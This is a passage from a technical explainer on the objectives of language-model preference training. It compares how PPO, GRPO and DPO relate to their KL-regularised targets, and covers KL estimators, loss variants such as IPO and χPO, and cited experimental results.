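5. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

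This is the policy gradient method. PPO takes several steps on each batch and limits how far these steps can move the model from the version that generated the answers.

If training in the three-answer example starts at the reference model and adjusts one logit per answer, the penalty is initially zero and the average reward is 0.463. Each logit's expected change is the answer's probability times its advantage, which gives 0.1 × 2.140 = 0.214 for A, −0.029 for B and −0.185 for C.

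### Baselines and the anchor's reward

A baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because it multiplies E[∇log π_θ(y)], which is zero. It can make gradient estimates much less noisy.

The same reasoning applies to the anchor's reward, which the logit win rate subtracts from the model's own reward. Dropping it changes neither the expected gradient nor the optimum. Its effect on the variance of the gradient estimate depends on what else the algorithm subtracts. The table gives the variance of a one-sample estimate of the gradient for A's logit at the start of training.

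| Quantity subtracted from r(y) | Variance |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.504 |
| reward of one answer sampled from the anchor | 0.375 |
| exact average reward, 0.463 | 0.326 |

Using a sampled anchor's reward as the baseline is better than having none, because on average it equals the right baseline. But PPO already learns a baseline, so the anchor's reward only adds noise.

Zhang and Ranganath tested both versions with PPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates over the initial model, in per cent.

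| Dataset | Anchor's reward | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | kept | 51.8 | 54.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | dropped | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| OpenAssistant | kept | 60.7 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| OpenAssistant | dropped | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |

Dropping the term helped greatly on the Anthropic data when β was small. On OpenAssistant, the gains at small β were within the reported errors of about 3.5 points, and at β = 0.1 dropping the term lowered performance by more than 6 points. Since both versions have the same target, these differences come from the training process.

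### Answers that the model never samples

The gradient is an average over the model's own answers, so an answer missing from a batch contributes nothing to the update. In the three-answer example, a batch of eight answers from the reference model has a 43 per cent chance of containing no A. If the baseline is the batch average, such a batch shifts probability from C to B and leaves A's logit unchanged. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so training on B may also change the probability of A, but A's reward does not affect the direction of that change.

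The KL penalty also acts on an answer only when the model samples it, so its effect weakens as the answer becomes rarer. Suppose training has cut C's probability to 0.001, although its target at β = 1 is 0.16, while A and B keep their proper ratio. The advantage is very large when the model produces C, about 5.2, but that happens only once in a thousand answers, so the expected push on C's logit is 0.005. If C had fallen only to 0.08, the expected push would be 0.058, eleven times as strong.

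In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study this problem in a model that mixes an old kind of answer with a new one. They prove that exact reverse KL training towards a target with both kinds retains both. With finite batches, however, a batch can contain no old answers, and the updates then resemble training on new answers alone. They address this by mixing stored old answers into the batches and reweighting them, which makes old answers appear regularly without changing the expected gradient.

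### Estimating the KL penalty

The penalty is also an average over all answers, and developers estimate it from samples. Write u = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) for a sampled answer y. John Schulman described three estimators in a 2020 blog post:

- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of k1 is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because u averages 1 over the model's answers. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1. If the model in the three-answer example has reached the RLHF target for β = 1, the true divergence is 0.611, and the standard deviation is 1.17 for k1 and 0.31 for k3. k2 is biased, since its average in this example is 0.874 instead of 0.611.

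#### The right value with the wrong gradient

Developers can use an estimator in two places. In the reward, it acts as a fixed number that lowers the answer's score, as in the five steps above. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimator itself. The software treats the sampled answers as given, so it misses the effect of the parameters on which answers the model samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what remains:

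- For k1, the gradient is ∇log π_θ(y), which averages zero. The penalty has no effect except to add noise.
- For k2, it is log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π_θ(y), which averages to the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The biased estimator gives the correct gradient.
- For k3, it is (1 − u) ∇log π_θ(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest averages to −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π_θ(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

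A k3 penalty in the loss therefore replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty. Tang and Munos call the regularisation "completely incidental", since it comes entirely from the term u − 1, which is included to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the estimator's average unchanged but multiplies the penalty's gradient by λ.

Putting k3 in the reward is worse. The expected gradient of this penalty is the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) minus the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), so the objective rewards increasing the forward KL. The forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability of an answer approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum and training can keep improving it by eliminating answers. The table shows where exact training would settle in the three-answer example with β = 1.

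| Penalty | Divergence it penalises | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | (0.540, 0.300, 0.160) |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | (0.642, 0.213, 0.145) |
| k1 in the loss | none | (1, 0, 0) |
| k3 in the reward | the first minus the second | no optimum |

#### Measurements

In small simulations, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 in the loss converges to the forward KL optimum. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the divergence grew as the parameters drifted at random.

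Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1, rewarding correct final answers. k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, which they attribute to the added noise. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better final models. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on university science questions for Qwen, and 16 and 4 per cent for Llama.

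These gains may come partly from a weaker constraint on the model, not only from the correct gradient. A larger β lowered accuracy in both stable configurations, and because the two penalise different divergences, the same β may have constrained the model less in one than in the other. Comparing them at equal divergence from the reference model would separate these explanations.

The same ranking appeared when an older version of the model generated the answers, which is common in large training runs because it reduces waiting time. In this setting, none of the four configurations has the correct gradient, but using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised runs that failed without a penalty.

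k3 can also be unstable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* reports this for models that generate text by refining many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), k3 in the loss produced sudden spikes in the gradient and k1 let the model drift without restraint, while k2 remained stable. The term u explains the spikes, because it grows exponentially as an answer's log-probability falls below its reference value.

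Better estimators can reduce the noise without changing the target. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) replace the sampled token's contribution at each position with an exact average over all possible next tokens. The resulting estimator is still unbiased and never has higher variance than k1. When they trained a model to write text with a chosen sentiment, it also made training steadier and more often achieved the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

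### Whole answers and single tokens

The target is a distribution over whole answers, but many programs compute the penalty separately for each token and differentiate the sum. Even with the right estimator, this gives only part of the gradient, because it leaves out how each token changes later penalties by affecting which tokens follow. The full gradient attributes to each token its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens.

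With k3 in the loss, the token-level penalty is a forward KL at each position, averaged over partial answers generated by the trained model, whereas a true forward KL between distributions over whole answers would average over partial answers from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 penalty does not give even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between those distributions.

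Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, nevertheless recommend token-level penalties for long chains of reasoning, where they found that the sequence-level version did not help. A sum of log-ratios over thousands of later tokens is a noisy signal for any single token, so the incomplete gradient may work better in practice. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent. But it also replaces the fixed reference model with a moving average of the trained model, so the gain cannot be attributed to the token-level penalty alone. With a moving reference, training also no longer has a fixed exponential target.

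### The target of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no learned baseline. The current model writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( their standard deviation ).

If all the answers in a GRPO group get the same reward, their advantages are zero. The standard version of GRPO puts the k3 estimate of the KL divergence in the loss. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the stationary policies of this version, the models that a further update would leave unchanged. Their analysis treats each answer as a single choice and ignores PPO-style clipping.

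Let P(y) be the average advantage of answer y when the current model π writes the rest of its group. GRPO treats advantages as constants when it computes the gradient. At a stationary policy, no small shift of probability between answers can help, so

P(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = c

for every answer, where c is a constant. Multiplying by π(y) and summing over answers gives c = β, because the advantages in each group add up to zero. Therefore

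π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − P(y)/β ).

This has the form of the forward KL target, not the exponential one. At a stationary point, the penalty acts as KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which Vojnovic and Yun call the reverse KL. P(y) depends on π, so the equation usually needs a numerical solution.

#### Groups of two and large groups

In a group of two, the better answer has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, regardless of how far apart their rewards are. P(y) is then the probability that another answer from the model has a lower reward than y, minus the probability that it has a higher one. In the three-answer example, P(A) = 1 − π(A). With β = 1, the equation for A becomes π(A) = 0.1/π(A), so π(A) is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.316.

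In a very large group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards approach their values under the current model, so P(y) is (r(y) − average reward)/s, where s is the standard deviation. Dividing the reward by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s, so the penalty weakens as the model concentrates on a few answers and s shrinks.

| Method, β = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.540 | 0.300 | 0.160 |
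| GRPO, groups of two | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.225 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.589 | 0.244 | 0.167 |

Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation exactly for prompts with only two possible answers. If the rewards are fixed numbers and the reference model gives the better answer a nonzero probability, however small, that answer's final probability is at least 1 − β with groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) with very large groups. At β = 0.04, the default they cite from a popular software library, these minimums are 0.96 and 0.998.

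#### Rewards learned from preferences

GRPO became popular for training with rewards for correct answers, where the size of the reward carries little information. But when a reward model is fitted to preferences, the gap between two answers' rewards represents how strongly judges prefer one to the other. Normalising the rewards can discard all of this information. The table shows the probability of the better answer for a prompt with two answers that are equally likely under the reference model.

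| Share of judges who prefer the better answer | β | RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.510 | 0.707 | 0.854 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.707 | 0.854 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.731 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

GRPO gives the same result whether judges are almost indifferent or nearly unanimous. At β = 0.04, it almost eliminates an answer that 49 per cent of judges prefer.

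One way to preserve the strength of preference is to score each group of two answers with a fresh vote from a judge instead of a fixed reward. The better answer then sometimes loses, and the more often it loses, the smaller its average advantage. At β = 0.04, its probability would be 0.618 if 51 per cent of judges prefer it and 0.976 if 90 per cent do. Vojnovic and Yun observe that, with this scoring, the reward part of the objective matches that of Nash learning.

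When a prompt has more than two answers, GRPO with large groups preserves the relative sizes of the reward gaps between them but not their overall scale. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 for one prompt and 2 for another, GRPO rescales both to a standard deviation of 1. When the small differences are mostly errors of the reward model, this rescaling magnifies the errors.

Two changes restore the exponential target. Multiplying the k3 term by the ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's gives it the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), and dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the plain reward. With groups of G answers, subtracting the group mean still multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 1/G, so β must be multiplied by the same factor.

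#### Where to add the KL penalty

Normalisation also complicates the advice to put k1 in the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, consider a model that earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In large groups, GRPO divides the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)), and the result is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. A prompt with a 1 per cent success rate therefore gets about five times the weight of one with a 50 per cent success rate. If developers subtract the KL penalty before normalising, differences in the penalty also change the group's mean and standard deviation, so the objective is no longer a reward term minus a separate KL term.

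Yao and colleagues report that this placement led to collapse. Their finding need not conflict with that of Shah and colleagues, whose main experiments subtracted a baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues instead normalise the rewards, then subtract β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios from each token's advantage. In their main experiment with a large model, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts and kept the model closer to the reference than a penalty in the loss did.

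### Forward KL and matching within a group

If a policy gradient rarely restores a lost answer, minimising the forward KL to the target, KL(π* ‖ π_θ), might restore it more reliably. In the earlier example, where C's probability has fallen to 0.001 and its target is 0.16, the expected push on C's logit would be 0.16 − 0.001 = 0.159, about thirty times as strong as with the reverse KL.

The forward KL is hard to estimate because it averages over answers from the target, and sampling from the target takes a lot of compute. Reweighting the model's own answers by π*(y)/π_θ(y) gives the right average, but C would still appear only once in a thousand answers, with a weight of 160. Most batches would contain no C, and the estimate would be extremely noisy.

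Training with forward KL also preserves only the kinds of answers in its training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that training on new answers alone drives the probability of the old kind to zero, even if the model already represents both kinds perfectly. If the data includes old answers, the model learns to produce them in the same proportion as they appear there.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* avoids sampling from the target by comparing probabilities within a group of G sampled answers. Its method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r_i/α), where r_i is the answer's reward and α controls how even the shares are. It then computes the model's shares from the average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares, weighted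 by λ, to the GRPO loss. It uses squared error instead of the forward KL because the forward KL's gradient can explode when the model's share of an answer approaches zero.

The method needs no extra samples, but it only loosely approximates the forward KL. Answers outside the sampled group contribute nothing, so the method cannot recover an answer that the model has stopped producing. The target shares also leave out the reference model, which affects training only through GRPO's KL penalty.

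Averaging over tokens also keeps the method from reaching its stated target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* states that perfect matching would make the probability of each answer proportional to exp(r/α). But with the per-token average, matching makes the difference in average log-probability between two answers equal to the difference in r/α. If both answers are 1,000 tokens long, the difference in total log-probability is 1,000 times as large, so a reward gap of only 0.01α would make the better answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Answers of equal length and equal reward would still be equally likely, so the method can preserve variety among such answers.

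DMPO improved results on optimisation puzzles such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. It scored 43.9 per cent for solution quality, compared with 40.1 per cent for GRPO. On versions with images, it scored 43.1 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent. Gains on mathematics and other tasks were about 2 per cent. These scores measure solution quality, so they only indirectly support the claim that DMPO preserves variety.

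## How DPO's loss relates to its target

RLHF's objective measures the model's distance from the exponential target, but developers can only estimate it by sampling answers from the model. DPO needs no sampling because its loss uses only the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. However, that loss compares preference probabilities instead of distributions over answers, so lowering it does not always bring the model closer to the target.

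### From the target to a loss

Solving the RLHF target for the reward, as in the earlier derivation, gives β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Replacing π* with the trained model gives the preference probability that this model implies:

p_θ(y ≻ y′) = σ(βΔ), where Δ = log( π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π_θ(y′)/π_ref(y′) ).

The margin Δ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of y relative to that of y′. If the judge preferred y, DPO's loss for the pair is −log σ(βΔ), the negative log-probability of the label.

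Different judges would not all label a pair the same way. Let s be the true probability that they prefer y, and s_θ the probability that the model implies. The average loss for the pair is then

−s log s_θ − (1 − s) log(1 − s_θ) = KL(s ‖ s_θ) + H(s).

This KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions. H(s), the entropy of the label, does not depend on the model. The gradient is

β (s_θ − s) ( ∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y′) ),

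so training changes the margin until the implied probability equals the true one.

The RLHF target gives the true preference probability for every pair of answers, so it minimises DPO's loss whichever pairs the dataset contains. Other models may minimise it too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes the RLHF solution as lying in DPO's solution set. The two methods are certain to give the same model only if the best-fitting rewards are finite, the comparisons link all the answers to one another, and the language model can represent the result.

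### A better loss with a worse model

RLHF and DPO can rank imperfect models differently even when they share an optimum. Zhang and Ranganath show this with two models in the three-answer example at β = 1. Model p gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and model q gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. Each preference pair contains one answer from the model under test and one from the reference model, and the labels follow the true preference probabilities.

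| Measure | Model p | Model q | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.588 | 0.638 | 0.476 |
| Forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π_θ) | 0.264 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*) | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.686 |
| Logit win rate | 1.127 | 1.169 | 1.064 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.611 |

DPO's loss and the forward KL are both lower for model p than for model q, while the reverse KL, which RLHF minimises, is lower for model q. Model q also has a higher win rate and diverges less from the reference model, so DPO lacks win rate correspondence even in its regularised form.

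The comparison between B and C explains most of the disagreement. Judges prefer B with probability 0.6. Model p implies a probability of 0.145, which gets the order wrong, and its loss on this pair is 1.221. Model q implies 0.972, which gets the order right but is far too high, so its loss is larger, at 1.444. Model q has the larger loss even though it almost never gives the worst answer, C, which model p gives a third of the time.

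DPO's loss also weights errors unevenly. Close to the target, the excess loss on a pair is about ½ s(1 − s) times the squared error in the implied reward difference. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.24 when B is compared with C and 0.09 when A is compared with B, so the same error adds 2.7 times as much loss in the closer comparison. A developer who cares about win rate would want more weight on the comparison between A and B, since A's share of the answers matters most.

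The loss can be even more misleading when the pairs are stored in advance. If both answers come from the reference model, model p has a loss of 0.841 and model q has a loss of 0.932. The untrained reference model has a lower loss of log 2, or 0.693, because it implies a probability of one half for every pair. Yet p and q each win about 70 per cent of comparisons with the reference model. Both models badly predict comparisons between B and C, which make up 69 per cent of the pairs with two different answers.

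Zhang and Ranganath suggest that this mismatch explains why some developers stop DPO after a single pass through the data, well before any sign of overfitting, or choose among saved versions of a model by win rate. Barla and colleagues warn that the loss on held-out pairs does not reliably show when to stop training.

### Answers that no pair covers

Training on a fixed dataset constrains a model only on the answers the dataset contains. Zhang and Ranganath describe a reference model that produces only two of three possible answers, so its data never include the third, which judges strongly dislike. A model trained on these data can rank the first two answers correctly but nearly always give the third. It then has a lower DPO loss than the reference model but loses most comparisons.

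The same thing happens in the three-answer example if the dataset compares only A with B. The loss then depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, and it is lowest when A is 1.8 times as likely as B, as in the target. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.018, 0.010 and 0.972 meets this condition. It has the lowest possible loss, but its win rate is 0.416 because it nearly always answers C. Adding comparisons between B and C would rule out this model. Comparisons between A and C would not be necessary, since under Bradley-Terry the other two pairs determine the odds between A and C.

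Real prompts have an enormous number of possible answers, and many datasets store only one pair of answers per prompt. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, discussed below, stresses that other models often wrote or filtered those answers. The probabilities that the network assigns to all other answers depend on how it generalises from the stored ones.

In RLHF, the rewards of answers that nobody compared also have to be estimated. But its KL penalty applies to any answer the model produces, so the model that nearly always answers C would receive a penalty of 0.79β. In DPO, the reference model affects the loss only through the probabilities of stored answers, so moving probability to C adds no penalty.

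#### When both answers become less likely

DPO can also lower the probability of the preferred answer, an effect called likelihood displacement. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, analyse a single gradient step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. To first order, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

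- ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l for the preferred answer
- g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² for the rejected answer.

The difference between these changes is ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin grows. But if ‖g_w‖² < g_w·g_l < ‖g_l‖², both answers become less likely. This can happen when the answers are similar, because it is hard to lower one's probability without lowering the other's. In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected answers fell throughout.

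Jian and colleagues also state that the rejected answer always loses at least as much probability as the preferred one, but this is true only of log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.01. If a training step lowers the first by 1 per cent and the second by 2 per cent, the preferred answer loses 0.005 and the rejected one only 0.0002.

With many labels, the target sometimes requires the probabilities of both answers in a pair to fall. How harmful such a fall is depends on which answers gain the lost probability. In the three-answer example, judges prefer B to C, but the target lowers B from 0.50 to 0.30 and C from 0.40 to 0.16 because A is better than either.

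To find out where the freed probability goes, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 responses to the question "11 × 12 = ?". They trained the model to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones, leaving out the response that was originally most likely. The correct responses became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended. The omitted response also became more likely, although no pair contained it. The experiment used only one prompt and one small model, but it suggests that freed probability tends to go to responses that were already likely.

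The problem is worse when a pair has only one label, because the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimises it. If training divides the preferred answer's probability by ten and the rejected answer's by a million, the loss on the pair at β = 1 is only about 0.00001, even though the model now gives the preferred answer a tenth as often as before.

Several remedies add information about absolute probabilities. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty based on the response the reference model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Jian and colleagues combine DPO with SFT and a term meant to keep the preferred answer's probability rising. Other methods add only an SFT loss on good answers. These additions make training more stable, but the combined loss generally no longer has the RLHF target as its optimum.

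### Other losses for the same pairs

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) describes most direct alignment methods by three choices: the loss function, the probabilities used to normalise the model's probabilities, and any extra constraint. In the table, Δ is the margin for a pair whose first answer, y, was preferred, and Δ₀ = log π_θ(y) − log π_θ(y′) is the same margin without the reference probabilities.

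| Method | Loss for one labelled pair | Margin at which the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | none |
| DPO with smoothed labels | −(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ) | (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε) |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | 1/(2β) |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, τ − Δ₀), plus an SFT term | τ or more, for the first part |
| SimPO | −log σ(βm − γ), where m is the gap in average log-probability per token | none |

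Label smoothing assumes each label is wrong with probability ε, which gives the loss a finite optimum. SLiC-HF's loss stops widening the margin between the preferred and rejected answers once it reaches τ. SimPO drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount.

#### IPO

IPO's squared loss penalises margins that are too large as well as those that are too small. With β = 0.1, the loss for a pair with one label is lowest at a margin of 5. If judges disagree and prefer y with probability s, the average loss is lowest at a margin of Δ = (s − ½)/β for IPO and logit(s)/β for DPO. For A against B in the three-answer example, these margins are 4 for IPO and 22 for DPO.

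If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO can fit every pair at once, but IPO usually cannot. In the example, IPO's ideal margins are 4 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 4.31 for A against C. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 5. IPO therefore finds a least-squares compromise, which depends on how often the dataset compares each pair. If both answers are drawn independently from the anchor, the compromise is exactly IPO's exponential target, with probabilities of (0.863, 0.104, 0.033). If the three pairs are equally common, it is (0.864, 0.100, 0.037). The difference is small here, but IPO has no general protection against an uneven dataset.

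The squared loss does have an advantage in curvature, which determines how tightly a small loss constrains the model. Its curvature is constant, while that of DPO's loss falls as the margin grows. When βΔ reaches 5, the curvature of DPO's loss is about 1/38 of its starting value. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the forward KL from the best model to the trained one that loosens as curvature falls or as the data cover the best model's answers less well. On a summarisation task, they found that the squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss and that dropping the reference probabilities reduced performance slightly but consistently.

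#### χPO

Huang and colleagues designed χPO (2024) for datasets with poor coverage. It keeps DPO's logistic loss but changes the implicit reward from β log u to β(u + log u), where u = π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), and caps the difference between two rewards. The extra u term comes from adding a chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of u, to the KL penalty.

The term hardly matters when u is small, but it limits large increases in u. At β = 0.1, overestimating an answer's reward by 1 multiplies its ratio u by about 22,000 under DPO, before normalisation. Under χPO, the same error adds at most 10 to u. However, χPO's target also stays closer to the reference model. In the three-answer example at β = 1, it is (0.226, 0.471, 0.303), with a win rate of 0.556, against 0.686 for DPO's. χPO and IPO therefore differ from DPO in their targets as well as in their losses.

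Barla and colleagues explain that this caution makes χPO's result competitive with any model whose answers the data cover well, even if coverage elsewhere is poor. DPO's theoretical guarantee requires data that cover every model training might return. But χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the stored answers. This is false for popular datasets such as UltraFeedback, which contains answers from GPT-4 and other models whose probabilities developers cannot obtain.

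PEPO avoids this assumption in the simplified setting its paper analyses. It trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data, corrects for differences in scale between their implicit rewards, and gives each answer the lowest of the models' corrected probabilities. An answer that is likely under only one model therefore stays rare. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution requires proposing an answer from one model and sometimes rejecting it, which takes longer when the models' probabilities differ more. PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models of 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters.

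### The two effects of β

In the exponential target, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that training does not always follow this pattern. The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), so β also scales every update. At the start, Δ is zero and the derivative is −β/2, so halving β halves the first step.

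Suppose training effectively stops once the size of this derivative falls below some level τ, because of noise or a limited number of steps. The final margin is then

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

If β is below 2τ, the model hardly moves. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks again beyond that point.

Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence per token barely changed at β = 0.0005, was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and was 0.54 at β = 0.01. These values are far below the common setting of 0.1, and adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale updates, partly mask the effect. However, very small values of β also failed in runs with AdamW.

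Losses at different values of β are not comparable either, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. In the three-answer example, the targets for β = 1 and β = 0.1 both imply the true preferences, so each has a loss of 0.613 on pairs from the reference model, even though their divergences from that model are 0.61 and 2.30. In several of Kruzhilov's experiments, two runs had nearly identical loss curves but KL divergences that differed several-fold.

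Kruzhilov's alternative loss has the same optimum but removes β's direct effect on update size. Developers can get part of the benefit by adjusting the learning rate whenever they change β. Otherwise, runs with different values of β also differ in training speed.

### Sampling pairs during training

Online DPO trains on answers from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a common procedure in which developers first fit a preference model to stored comparisons. In each round, the language model writes several answers to every prompt, the preference model selects the most and least preferred, and an ordinary DPO step trains the language model on that pair. In the paper's experiments, this iterative version consistently had a higher win rate than DPO on fixed data.

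New pairs that include the model's own answers address poor coverage. The model that answers C 97 per cent of the time had the lowest possible loss when the data compared only A with B. If each new pair contains one answer from this model and one from the reference model, the model's loss is 1.95, almost three times the untrained model's. The gradient then moves probability away from C. Any answer that gains probability by accident soon appears in the data, where a judge can reject it.

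Online sampling still does not make DPO's loss equivalent to win rate. In the comparison of models p and q, the answers came from the model being tested, yet DPO's loss favoured the worse model. As in RLHF, sampling does little for answers that the model almost never produces. Online sampling also requires a judge for the new answers, usually a fitted model that makes errors.

If the label always marks the answer that the preference model rates as more likely to win, even when that probability is only 0.6, DPO treats the preference as certain and keeps widening the margin between the two answers. Drawing each label at random from the estimated probability would preserve the original target.

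Better sampling can bring DPO's updates closer to RLHF's. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses PILAF, which mixes two kinds of pair. Some pairs contain two answers from the current model. Others contain one answer from a distribution that exaggerates the current model's changes from the reference model, and one from a distribution that partly reverses them. The mixture contains more lopsided pairs, in proportion to 1/(s_θ(1 − s_θ)). Near the target, this cancels the factor s(1 − s), which gives those pairs little weight in DPO's updates.

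Shi and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss is then proportional to the gradient of RLHF's objective, apart from an error term. This error can be large when the implicit reward is still far from the true one, so the gradients are furthest from proportional early in training.

### Models that cannot represent the target

The derivation assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over answers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when it cannot. DPO then finds the implicit rewards that best fit the true preferences among those the model can express, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. These weights can determine which rewards DPO finds, although they would make no difference if the model were fully flexible.

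The example has three answers, U, V and W, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each equal probability. The trained model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for U, V and W are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so U and V cannot both be more likely than W. A positive θ favours U, and a negative θ favours V, which has the highest reward.

If nearly all comparisons are between U and W, DPO fits that pair and sets θ = 1/β. This raises U correctly but lowers V. The table gives the exact results for β = 1, with unlimited labels.

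| Method and data | U | V | W | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only U against W | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

With unbalanced data, training with DPO lowers the average reward, even though every label is honest and the reference model covers all three answers. With balanced data, θ has the right sign, but DPO's average reward is still well below RLHF's. RLHF does better because it first learns the rewards without the single-parameter restriction, then looks for the best model that the parameter allows.

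Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the implicit rewards during training. These variables can absorb only the parts of the reward that do not affect the direction of RLHF's first step away from the reference model. In the example, those parts are a reward shared equally by U and V and a separate reward for W. AuxDPO can then fit all three preferences exactly, with θ = −1/(2β). For large β, where the analysis applies, this is also the RLHF solution. In experiments with language models, AuxDPO consistently outperformed DPO on held-out human preferences.

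An RLHF reward model can also be restricted, for example by its size. OpenAI's early RLHF work used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with restrictions on the reward model, the policy, both or neither, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score the final models by true reward minus the KL penalty.

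| Reward model can represent the true reward | Language model can represent the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the target |
| yes | no | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| no | yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| no | no | either can do better |

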